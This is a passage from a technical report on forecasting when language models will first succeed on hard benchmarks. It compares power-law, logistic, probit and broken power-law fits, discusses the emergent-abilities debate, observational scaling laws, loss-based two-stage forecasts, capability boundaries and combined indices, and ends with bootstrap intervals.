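If a break is perfectly sharp, the curve below it is the same as it would be without one. A more gradual break also changes the curve at lower compute, but only slightly. The next table keeps the first segment of the running example fixed, doubles the exponent at $x = 2$ and varies the sharpness. It shows how far the larger model's score would rise above the unbroken power law, and how many attempts it would take for that difference to reach two standard errors.

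| Sharpness $f$ | Width of the change (decades) | Relative rise at the larger model | Attempts needed to detect it | First success (decades) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 7 parts in a trillion | about $10^{26}$ | 2.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.35% | about 660 million | 2.64 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 6.9% | about 1.7 million | 2.60 |

Forecasting is harder than these figures suggest, because they are calculated as if the first segment were known exactly. With only two models, a forecaster would read a 6.9% rise as a slightly steeper power law.

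Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained small neural networks to add four-digit numbers. They used between 144 and 1,008 training examples and averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each size. The curve had a sharp break at about 415 examples, and they could extrapolate it accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples.

To find out how much of this was due to noise, they repeated the fit on noise-free points generated from the fitted formula. The fit still needed points up to about 415 examples. Noise therefore explains why the real data had to extend to 720 examples instead of 415, but no number of extra training runs would have allowed a forecast from well below the break. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

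Results from weak models can also become less useful for forecasting once stronger models exist. Caballero and colleagues found that when the data extend well past a sharp break, points below the break often don't improve the forecast. They suggest trying several cut-off points, fitting the curve only to the data above each one, and keeping the cut-off whose fit best predicts the performance of the largest models available for fitting.

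### Tests against four rival curves

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four others in a set of *backtests*, in which a forecaster fits a curve to smaller or earlier models and checks it against larger or later ones. The data came from Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. Three of the rivals were variants of a power law for the error: a plain one, one with a limit added, and one with a shift term that makes it level off. The fourth was the sigmoid-like curve that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had proposed:

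$$\frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\infty}{(\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon)^{\alpha}} = \beta q^{c}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error, $\varepsilon_0$ is the error from random guessing, $\varepsilon_\infty$ is the lowest error the model can reach, and $c$ is negative. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wanted a curve that fit all three stages they saw in learning curves: little better than guessing at first, then rapid improvement, then a steady power law. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives a power law with a limit, and setting it to 1 gives a logistic curve in the logarithm of $q$.

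Near the floor, where $\varepsilon$ is close to $\varepsilon_0$, the formula reduces to a power law for the success rate with exponent $|c|/\alpha$. Near the limit, the remaining error falls with exponent $|c|$. The parameter $\alpha$ lets the two ends of the curve have different slopes, but the curve still cannot steepen on the log-log plot as it leaves the floor. With a ceiling of 100%, the formula puts the first success in the running example at 3.32 decades for $\alpha = 0.5$ and at 3.30 for $\alpha = 2$, almost the same as with the logistic curve.

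The next table shows how often each formula gave the most accurate extrapolation.

| Curve | 72 image tasks | 20 language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.78% | 10% |
| Power law with a limit | 4.17% | 5% |
| Power law with a shift | 9.72% | 10% |
| Sigmoid-like curve | 13.89% | 0% |
| Broken power law | 69.44% | 75% |

The broken power law clearly extrapolated better overall, sometimes by a large margin. For one image-recognition network tested on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the typical extrapolation error was 0.7% for the broken power law, 3.1% for the sigmoid-like curve and 12.7% for the plain power law. There were exceptions, such as a unit-conversion task where the broken power law's error was about seven times that of the shifted power law.

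The tests were much easier than forecasting a first success, though. Unless Caballero and colleagues state otherwise, they fitted the formula to points that already included the region around a break, so the bend was visible in the data. A forecaster with only near-zero scores would have to predict the bend before seeing any of it.

The extrapolations were also short. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fitted each curve to the lower half of the range and tested it on the upper half, so the largest held-out point was only twice the largest fitted one, or 0.3 decades beyond it. In the running example, the power law has to reach 2.29 decades past the larger model. Caballero and colleagues show accurate extrapolations over factors of more than ten, and more than 100,000 in one appendix, but these are individual examples and do not give a success rate. They add that when model size is on the horizontal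 axis, many tasks would need considerably more than the seven fitted points that were enough for their examples, because results vary so much between training runs.

The language tasks were also favourable. Half came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues picked the five BIG-Bench tasks on which training helped most and tested each in two versions.

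A less obvious problem is that a formula could do well in these tests and still be badly wrong about near-zero scores, because the tests scored each forecast by its relative error in the error rate. Suppose a curve predicts a success rate of 0.05% and the true rate is 2%. The forecast is too low by a factor of 40 and misses the first success, but the error rates are 99.95% and 98%, a relative difference of only 2%. That is within the range of relative errors for the various curves on the BIG-Bench tasks, about 0.1% to 3%.

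### How often slopes change

Caballero and colleagues found at least one break in every curve they plotted, but they chose the curves to show what their formula can do. Lourie and colleagues come closer to measuring how common such curves are. They took 46 tasks on which another group had tested a range of language models, and checked whether each task's scores followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the models' loss, such as an exponential. The scores did so for 18 tasks, the 39% mentioned earlier.

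Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. Larger models did worse on some tasks, and on others the score rose and fell, was too noisy, or had no clear trend. The last group, which they call "breakthrough" scaling, followed something closer to an S-curve. Only some of these patterns are breaks in the sense used here, so the result does not mean that slopes change on 61% of tasks. They illustrate the groups with plots but give no numerical rule for sorting tasks, so another reader might sort some of the borderline tasks differently.

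The same task can change category when the experimental setup changes. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had used. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one group's results and followed a clean trend in the other's. The groups had used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, one group's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A forecaster whose models all score near zero is likely to have the same problem.

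*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports from earlier literature that benchmark accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute in controlled experiments, where one team trains a series of models in the same way, but often does not in realistic settings, where models come from different training pipelines. A developer forecasting its next model from its own smaller ones therefore has some reason to expect fewer breaks than an outsider comparing models from several companies, as long as the training recipe stays the same.

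### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated sudden changes in slope mostly under the name of *emergent abilities*. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In their examples, scores stay near the guessing rate over a wide range of compute and then rise well above it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. LaMDA models jumped at about $10^{23}$ FLOP. Wei and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such abilities.

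One of their examples shows how a flat stretch can mislead. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, did no better than chance when given one worked example. GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. But PaLM, a later model with a similar design, beat chance at about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly eight times as much compute.

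*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Language models produce text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If an answer is $L$ tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability $p$, the chance of a fully correct answer is about $p^L$. Steady progress on each token therefore looks like a jump when only fully correct answers count. With five tokens, raising $p$ from 50% to 80% lifts the score from 3% to 33%.

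They tested this on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring an exact match, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the exact-match rule but generated many more test questions, every model scored above chance, including small ones that had seemed unable to do the task. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench and found that more than 92% of them used one of two scoring rules, either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct. For the LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the *Brier score*, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

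Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument, noting that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress. They found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among models whose scores were flat. But they did not think the metric fully explained the jumps in score, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get right, and because they could not predict from the improvement in loss when the score would rise.

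The second objection matters most for forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simple model, which is the minus-log-score form with model size in place of compute. It has no break, but a forecaster still has to know that it is the right curve. Suppose the answers in the running example are five tokens long and errors are independent. The success rates per token are then 16% for the smaller model and 22% for the larger, and the first success requires 46%. Scoring each token makes progress easy to measure, but it doesn't show which curve to use. A power law through the two models' rates reaches 46% at 3.29 decades, a logistic curve at 3.78, the minus-log-score form at 4.46 and a straight line at 4.97.

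There is also evidence that some thresholds remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models and tested them on twelve datasets. On eight, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems), scores stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. The 28 smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, all stayed close to chance on those four datasets, so a forecaster who had only those models would have seen no sign of the rise.

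Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam datasets with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option still stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they point out that this need not mean the models were getting better at the task, since a model can improve its score just by spreading its probability more evenly over the four options. They did not report the same check for the maths problems, where answers are long and the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues applies most directly.

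Later work has not ended the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of all-or-nothing scoring, looks for abrupt changes using continuous measures inside the models, and still reports some. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two clusters. An average over many such runs can rise gradually while each run either has the ability or lacks it. If one run in ten scores 20% and the rest score zero, the mean is 2%, enough to expect one success on 50 tasks, but nine developers in ten would see none. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

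Both sides can be right about different tasks, and a forecaster can partly check which case applies by giving weak models many attempts. If all-or-nothing scoring is hiding steady progress, enough attempts will show that their success rates are above the floor and rising, as they did for GPT-3's arithmetic. If there is a real threshold, weak models will stay at the floor however many attempts they get. But rising success rates do not rule out a later break. In the running example, the rates are rising and the exponent could still double at $x = 2$.

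### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The best score on the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from near zero to more than half of the available points within six months. The benchmark is a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. At its release in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. (The original version gave 0.37%, for a Google model.) The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

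A forecaster could have fitted curves to the first two scores, with release date on the horizontal axis, and predicted the third. Counting from 25 March, the first two scores are 121 days apart, and the second and third are 41 days apart. An exponential in time takes the place of the power law here because it multiplies the score by a fixed factor per day.

| Curve | Forecast for 3 September | Forecast minus actual score (points) |
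|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 121% | +58 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 66% | +3 |
| Probit | 57% | −6 |
| Minus-log-score | 48% | −14 |
| Linear | 40% | −22 |

The logistic curve came closest, and the exponential predicted an impossible score. Using a different starting date in March would put the logistic forecast between 60% and 68%, and using the original 0.37% would raise it to 68%.

This is weak evidence for using a logistic curve near the floor. The second score was 30%, far from the floor, so the forecast was about the middle of the curve, where a ceiling of 100% helps a great deal. A fair test would have been to predict July's 30% from the scores available in March, but every leading model then scored 0.50% or less, so there was no trend to fit.

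The scores also come from different developers' models, the first two from Anthropic and the third from OpenAI, so the curve describes the best result from any company at a given date. A different developer might have released a stronger or weaker model that week, and the logistic curve's lead over the probit curve was only about two and a half points.

The third score depends on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation treats as the basis for fair comparison. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's context-management features. Against that score, the logistic forecast was 34 points too low, and the exponential forecast, capped at 100%, was almost exactly right.

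## Compute, loss or measured capability as the horizontal axis

Most of the curves so far use the logarithm of training compute as the horizontal axis. Forecasters also plot scores against a model's loss or its results on other benchmarks, and they often report that a sigmoid fits those plots too. A curve that is a sigmoid on one axis is usually not a sigmoid on another, so choosing an axis also means choosing a functional form.

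Suppose $S$ is some measure of a model's capability, and the score on the target benchmark is a logistic curve in $S$:

$$p = \sigma(a + bS), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If capability $S$ rises linearly with log compute $x$, so that $S = \theta x + \nu$, then the score is $p = \sigma\big((a + b\nu) + b\theta x\big)$, which is a logistic curve in log compute as well. If capability is some other rising function of log compute, $S = g(x)$, then the score is $\sigma(a + b\,g(x))$, which can be any rising curve between 0% and 100%, depending on $g$.

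The probit curve and the minus-log-score form are therefore also logistic curves, but on an axis where progress slows down. This is why they predict a later first success in the running example.

A bend in the relation between capability and compute changes how much compute is needed for the first success. If the capability scale puts the smaller model at 0 and the larger at 1, the logistic curve reaches 2% at a capability of 3.30. An example of a bend is capability rising by one unit per tenfold increase in compute up to $x = 2$ and at a different rate after that.

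| Capability gained per decade after $x = 2$ | First success (decades) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.87 |
| 1.0 | 3.30 |
| 0.7 | 3.86 |

The first success comes at the same capability in every row, but the compute needed to reach it varies almost tenfold. On the compute axis, each of these bends is a break like the ones Caballero and colleagues modelled. A forecaster who uses a capability axis has a better chance of noticing a bend, because easier benchmarks can measure capability while the target score is still close to zero. In the bottom row, a model at $x = 3$ would not yet have reached the first success, but its results on easier benchmarks would already show the slowdown.

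With measured capability as the horizontal axis, measurement can therefore reduce part of the uncertainty about the curve's shape. The rest of the uncertainty is about how the target score depends on capability, and near-zero scores constrain that relationship no better than before.

### Observational scaling laws

Compute is a poor measure for comparing models from different developers. OPT-66B took about $7.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train and scored 27% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Phi-2 took about a third as much compute and scored 58%. These figures come from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Ruan and colleagues wanted to fit one curve to public models from many developers, because a single developer's family usually has only three to five models. When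 they extrapolated from compute within one family, they typically needed at least five models, and each of the two families they tested gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

Ruan and colleagues replace compute with an *observational capability axis*, built from models' scores on other benchmarks. They start with a benchmark matrix, a table of scores with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model. They collected scores for 77 base models (models before any fine-tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual understanding.

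Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum, or component, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. The second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. These three components, $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$, can therefore replace the eight scores with little loss of information.

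A sigmoid then links these three numbers to the target score:

$$P = \beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha, \qquad p = (1-h) + h\,\sigma(P).$$

The weights $\beta$ and the constant $\alpha$ are fitted to the target task. The term $1-h$ is a floor, constrained to lie between 0 and 20%. In most of the experiments, the best-fitting floor was zero.

The last step makes the axis easier to read. Ruan and colleagues pick a reference family, Llama-2, and fit a straight line $P = w\log_{10}C + b$ to its models. They then turn any other model's $P$ into an *equivalent FLOP* figure, $\bar{C}$:

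$$\log_{10}\bar{C} = \frac{P - b}{w}.$$

This is the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to match the other model on the target task. The conversion only relabels the axis, since the forecast depends on $P$. It also relies on a line through three Llama-2 models that span only a factor of ten in compute, from $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ to $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, while the 77 models range from about $10^{20}$ to $6 \times 10^{24}$.

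The method assumes that capability is linear in log compute within a family. Ruan and colleagues checked this and found that a straight line explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component in each comparable family. This is good support for a rising trend, but the check could easily miss a bend. For five models evenly spaced in log compute, a straight line would still explain 97% of the variation if capability rose half as fast after the third model.

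Measured capability is also hard to use in practice for forecasting a first success, because it comes from a model's benchmark scores and a planned model has none. Ruan and colleagues say that their laws mainly suit questions about existing models, such as how much a prompting technique will help, and do not carry over directly to decisions about pretraining. A developer would first have to forecast the planned model's capability, which again depends on the relation between capability and compute.

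### The test on "emergent" tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the first two, they fitted the curve to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B and held out the 30 with more. The curve predicted the stronger models accurately when the horizontal axis combined three components. With compute as the axis, it fitted the weaker models less well and predicted the stronger ones much worse.

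They also tested whether this depended on where they split the models. They varied the held-out share from 60% down to 5%, and in some runs split by accuracy instead of compute. The three-component axis had a much lower error overall in seven of eight comparisons.

How close these forecasts came to starting from zero depends on how many of the fitted models were already above the floor. Ruan and colleagues describe the fitted models as performing poorly or slightly above random but give no count. As a rough estimate, applying their published formula for word unscrambling to the 47 models' benchmark scores gives about a dozen models a predicted score above 2%, which is one success in 50 tasks.

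The next table uses the same formulas, taking their unit of compute to be $10^{21}$ FLOP, as in their list of models. It shows each fitted curve's value at the cutoff (the end of the fitted data) and the point where the curve crosses 2%.

| Task | Cutoff (FLOP) | Fitted score at the cutoff | Curve crosses 2% at (equivalent FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 9% | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
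| Persian questions | $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ | 2% | $9.0 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Three-digit subtraction | $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 16% | $8.2 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Two-digit multiplication | $2.1 \times 10^{22}$ | 18% | $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ |

On three of the four tasks, models first succeeded well inside the fitted range, so the forecast was of how quickly scores would rise afterwards. Only the forecast for the Persian task resembled one from near-zero scores. Ruan and colleagues use it as their example of a task where very few fitted models scored above random guessing, and note that the confidence interval can be wider in such cases.

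Ruan and colleagues made two changes for the arithmetic tasks. They lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its original value, which by their list leaves 30 models to fit, because too many of the models fitted under the original cutoff were already close to perfect, making the forecast trivial. They also dropped GSM8K from the benchmark matrix, because its word problems may include the same arithmetic, and an axis that contains the target task would make prediction too easy. Both changes made the test harder and fairer. However, Ruan and colleagues could choose the lower cutoff only because they already knew how the models scored, which someone forecasting a new benchmark would not know.

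The axis also varies by task, because each task gets its own weights. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, by far the largest weight is on XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Ten extra percentage points on XWinograd multiply the predicted odds of a correct subtraction by about 31. There is no obvious reason why pronouns should matter so much for subtraction, so the weight probably reflects which models happened to be good at both.

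The capability axis has four parameters to fit, three weights and a constant, compared with two for a logistic curve in compute. If every model in the fit scores near zero, the forecaster cannot tell from the scores which mixture of abilities matters for the task, and has to assume the weights, for example by using the first component alone.

To avoid tuning the method to known results, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them on later models. By September they had 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was far larger than most of the models they had fitted. The formulas predicted the four tasks well. Their forecasts for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off, though still better than forecasts from compute. This test is much stronger evidence than one on models that were already available. It shows that the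 capability axis carries over to new families, but it provides little evidence about first successes, because most of the fitted curves had already passed that point.

The method needs some successes in the data it is fitted to, which limited its use on harder benchmarks. For GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH and BBH, Ruan and colleagues reported needing a higher cutoff to include enough models with non-trivial scores. They chose only benchmarks on which at least some open models already did reasonably well, which ruled out two others from the same leaderboard. This criterion would also have excluded any benchmark on which every existing model scores near zero.

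### From compute to loss to accuracy

Loss is another possible axis, and it falls steadily even when accuracy stays at its minimum. A two-stage forecast fits one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to accuracy. Will Held used this method to forecast the accuracy of the largest model in the Delphi series, which he introduced in 2026. Van Adrichem and colleagues later retested the method on the ten compute budgets he had used.

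They measured loss in bits per byte on the worked solutions to GSM8K problems. This is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a solution using the model's predictions, so a lower figure means that the model finds the correct solution less surprising. If $\ell$ is this loss and $x$ is log compute, the two stages are

$$\ell(x) = \ell_\infty + A\,10^{-\alpha x}, \qquad p = \sigma(b_0 + b_1 \ell),$$

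where $b_1$ is negative and $\ell_\infty$ is the limit that the loss approaches. Substituting the first equation into the second gives accuracy as a function of compute, but the result isn't a logistic curve in log compute. The part of the loss above the limit shrinks by a constant fraction per decade, so each decade removes less loss than the one before. Accuracy also has a ceiling of $\sigma(b_0 + b_1\ell_\infty)$, which can be well below 100%.

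Suppose that, in the running example, a sigmoid in loss passes exactly through both known scores. The first success then depends on how quickly the loss approaches its limit.

| Fall per decade in loss above the limit | First success (decades) | Ceiling on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.81 | 99.9% |
| 20% | 4.84 | 24% |
| 30% | 13.2 | 2.1% |

A logistic curve in log compute puts the first success at 3.30 decades, earlier than in any row of the table. The main benefit of the two-stage route is that the forecaster can estimate the rate in the left-hand column from loss measurements on weak models, even if those models answer nothing correctly. But the table's figures depend on knowing the second stage, which is hard to estimate from near-zero scores.

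Van Adrichem and colleagues found this problem when they fitted both stages to only the smallest Delphi models. The forecast was essentially a flat line at zero and missed the largest model's accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points, depending on how many models they included. The second-stage sigmoid had only near-zero scores to fit, as a sigmoid in compute would have had, so measuring the loss precisely didn't help predict where accuracy would begin to rise.

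Held had solved this by adding models from outside the series that were more accurate than the model he wanted to predict. Van Adrichem and colleagues did the same with his eleven outside models. The sigmoid from loss to accuracy now fitted well, but the forecasts were still poor when they held out enough of the larger Delphi models. The error now came mainly from the first stage, which predicts loss. The largest model, at $10^{23}$ FLOP, is near the steepest part of the sigmoid, where a small error in predicted loss becomes a large error in accuracy.

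Suppose, as a made-up example, that accuracy rises from 1% to 50% as the loss falls from 0.60 to 0.50 bits per byte. A model with a true accuracy of 26% would have a loss of about 0.523. If the forecast of its loss is 2% too high, the predicted accuracy is 18%, and if it is 2% too low, the predicted accuracy is 36%. For comparison, van Adrichem and colleagues' measurements of loss differed from Held's by up to 2.1% for the same models, because the two sets of tests used slightly different problems and prompts.

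Near the floor, the same error would turn a true score of 0.05% into 0.08%, a difference too small to notice on a plot. In the running example, though, an error of that size shifts the first success by about 0.3 decades of compute, or a factor of two.

As with the stronger models that Xiao and colleagues borrowed, the forecast also depends on the outside models following the same curve as the series being forecast. And for a developer training the most capable model yet, no stronger outside model exists. Van Adrichem and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume one in that case. (Their own forecasts for Delphi, which give the weak models hints, avoid the need for stronger models of the same kind.)

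Loss is an even less reliable axis for models that were trained further after pretraining. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the first-stage curve to four families of such models and found that bits per byte fell much less regularly with model size than it did for Delphi. In three families, the estimated limit $\ell_\infty$ was zero, the lowest value the fit allowed, so the data could not identify it.

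Loss also doesn't always rank weak models correctly. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked two sets of seven models scoring near zero by their loss on correct solutions, then compared these rankings with ones based on at least a thousand attempts per problem. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam. The models came from several families, so loss may well rank models better within a single family. But if the horizontal axis doesn't order the models correctly, no curve plotted against it will forecast their scores well.

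### The upper edge of scores at a given compute

Two models with the same training compute can have very different scores, and a curve fitted to the average gives little information about the best models. Those may matter most to a safety team, because the first success anywhere will probably come from an unusually good training recipe. In the running example, the power law grows fivefold with each tenfold increase in compute, so a recipe with five times the typical success rate would reach the first success with a tenth of the compute.

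*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates this upper edge directly. It uses more than 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, most of them fine-tuned versions of open base models, and plots their scores on six benchmarks against the pretraining compute of the base model. The *capability boundary* is the score that 98% of models at a given compute do not exceed. The fitted curve is a sigmoid with a free floor and ceiling:

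$$q(x) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + bx).$$

The fit penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the cloud of data points.

The paper uses the 98th percentile instead of the maximum because a single odd model can set the maximum. One fine-tuned version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 48% on the hardest problems in MATH, while the next best version of the same base model scored 8%. A result like that could come from training on the test questions. The maximum also tends to rise as people test more models, even if the models aren't improving.

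To test whether the boundary is stable over time, the paper divides models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fits the curve to one period and tests it on the next. On four benchmarks (BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the multi-step reasoning test MuSR), the share of newer models under the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many newer models scored above the old boundary on the hardest MATH problems and, to a lesser extent, on the instruction-following test IFEval, so the boundary had moved up, most clearly between the first two periods.

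The paper also tests about 2,400 models that were missing from the original leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. The old boundaries mostly held. The main exceptions were again on MATH, where the boundary rose mainly at high compute and showed little improvement at low compute. This is a problem for forecasts that start from weak models, because those models would have shown almost none of the change.

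The shift is even more striking when models are compared by size instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better methods don't explain the whole rise, because newer models of a given size often train on more text and so use more compute. Still, a forecaster who looked only at early 13-billion-parameter models would have seen maths scores near zero, and could easily have concluded that success needed a far larger model.

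These results support a sigmoid boundary less firmly than they might seem to. The comparison covered only the range of compute that both periods shared, so it did not test extrapolation to larger models. Coverage alone is also a fairly forgiving test. The average error in coverage was 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid, 2.4 for a more flexible curve, and only 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

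Near the floor, a high percentile can also reflect luck instead of ability. Suppose many models have a true success rate of 0.05%, and each tries 50 tasks once. About 2.5% of them will solve at least one task. The 98th percentile of their measured scores is therefore 2%, forty times the true rate, and the boundary would show a first success that no model could be expected to repeat.

Pretraining compute also excludes later training, which causes much of the spread in scores. Base models were close to the boundary for fine-tuned models on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. A compute axis therefore suits tests of knowledge better than tests of reasoning, where the same base model can score very differently after further training.

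The paper found a similar divide among leading commercial models with known compute. Scores on the hardest GPQA questions clearly rose with compute, but scores on the hardest MATH problems and a mock AIME did not.

### Combined indices

A combined index puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that a single number describes each model's capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a prominent example. It works much like the scoring of a school examination in which pupils sit different papers. Each model $m$ has a capability $S_m$, each benchmark $j$ has a difficulty $D_j$ and a slope $k_j$, and the expected score is

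$$p_{mj} = \sigma\big(k_j(S_m - D_j)\big).$$

The fit estimates all of these values together, so two models that have never taken the same benchmark can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. Psychologists call this approach item response theory, and Ruan and colleagues note that their method resembles it.

Using an index as the horizontal axis does not require developers to disclose training compute, which many no longer do, and an index covers a wide range of ability. Ruan and colleagues found that their first component separated models smoothly across at least five orders of magnitude of compute. Single benchmarks did not, because strong models scored near the maximum on the easy ones and weak models were guessing on the hard ones.

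The formula also contains a strong assumption about near-zero scores, because it treats every benchmark score as a logistic function of capability with a floor of zero. A forecaster who uses the index to predict a first success relies on this shape, even though the scores that determine the index come mostly from the middle of other benchmarks' curves. If the true curve were a probit, the index could fit those benchmarks almost equally well and the forecast of the first success could still be wrong.

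How much saturation distorts an index depends on how the index is built. Suppose the index is a plain average of scores, and its benchmarks follow a logistic curve with the slope of the running example. Starting from 50%, the average rises by 33 percentage points over the first tenfold increase in compute, 13 over the second and 3 over the third. Capability seems to stall, but only because the scores are nearing their maximum. A harder target benchmark, plotted against this average, would appear to take off suddenly. Principal components have the same weakness, since they are weighted sums of raw scores.

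The logistic formula corrects for this on average, but it cannot restore the lost information. At a score of 99%, it takes about 25 times as many questions to locate a model on the scale as precisely as at 50%. The index therefore needs harder benchmarks as models improve. Because the fit estimates everything together, adding a benchmark can change the values of older models. Forecasters should state which edition of the index they use.

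*Prescriptive Scaling* also examined the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that all six of its benchmarks had levelled off by the third of four periods. More compute still clearly raised scores on MMLU, but brought little or no gain on the other five. The paper concludes that these benchmarks were too old or that test questions had leaked into training data. An index built from them would have shown almost no progress while scores on harder ones were still rising.

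Changes in training method cause a different problem because they can raise one ability much more than another. For example, the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. On the log-odds scale that the formula uses, the first rise is more than three times as large as the second. An index that averages the two would understate progress in maths and overstate progress in knowledge. If a forecaster had used older models to fit a curve relating a maths benchmark to the index, newer models would reach their first success at a lower index value than the curve predicted.

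Using more than one component would help with this, but the forecaster would then need to know how each one grows. *Prescriptive Scaling* found that only the first component of its scores clearly rose with compute, while the boundaries of the second and third were almost flat. Ruan and colleagues' formulas for arithmetic depend heavily on their second and third components. The two sets of components come from different benchmarks, so they may not measure the same things. But if a task depends on abilities that do not rise with compute, the forecaster cannot use a planned model's compute to predict when models will first succeed at the task.

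Forecasting a score from a capability index also requires predicting when a model will reach the relevant index value. That takes a second curve, usually against compute or release date, with its own choice of form. Pimpale and colleagues have backtested six forecasting methods, some direct and some using an intermediate measure such as an index. Each extra stage can make better use of the available data, but its errors carry into the next. An interval that covers only the step from index to score omits the uncertainty about when a model will reach that index value.

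## What ordinary forecast intervals leave out

Forecasters often publish an interval with their estimate, such as a 95% range of dates. They usually calculate it from a single curve, so it accounts for random error in the measurements but not for uncertainty about which curve to use. In the running example, such an interval can be very narrow and still exclude most of the forecasts from curves that fit the data perfectly.

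### How to make an interval from one curve

One common method is the *bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the measurements by drawing random samples from the existing data.

1. Fit the chosen type of curve to the data and note its forecast.
2. Build a substitute data set of the same size by drawing results at random from the original. Each draw is from the full set, so some results appear more than once and others not at all.
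3. Fit the same type of curve to the substitute data and note its forecast.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the forecasts.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from what the forecaster resamples. Resampling attempts accounts for luck on individual attempts, resampling tasks accounts for the choice of tasks, and resampling models accounts for the choice of models. The running example has only two models, so half of the resampled pairs would contain the same model twice and give no slope. The forecaster therefore has to resample attempts.

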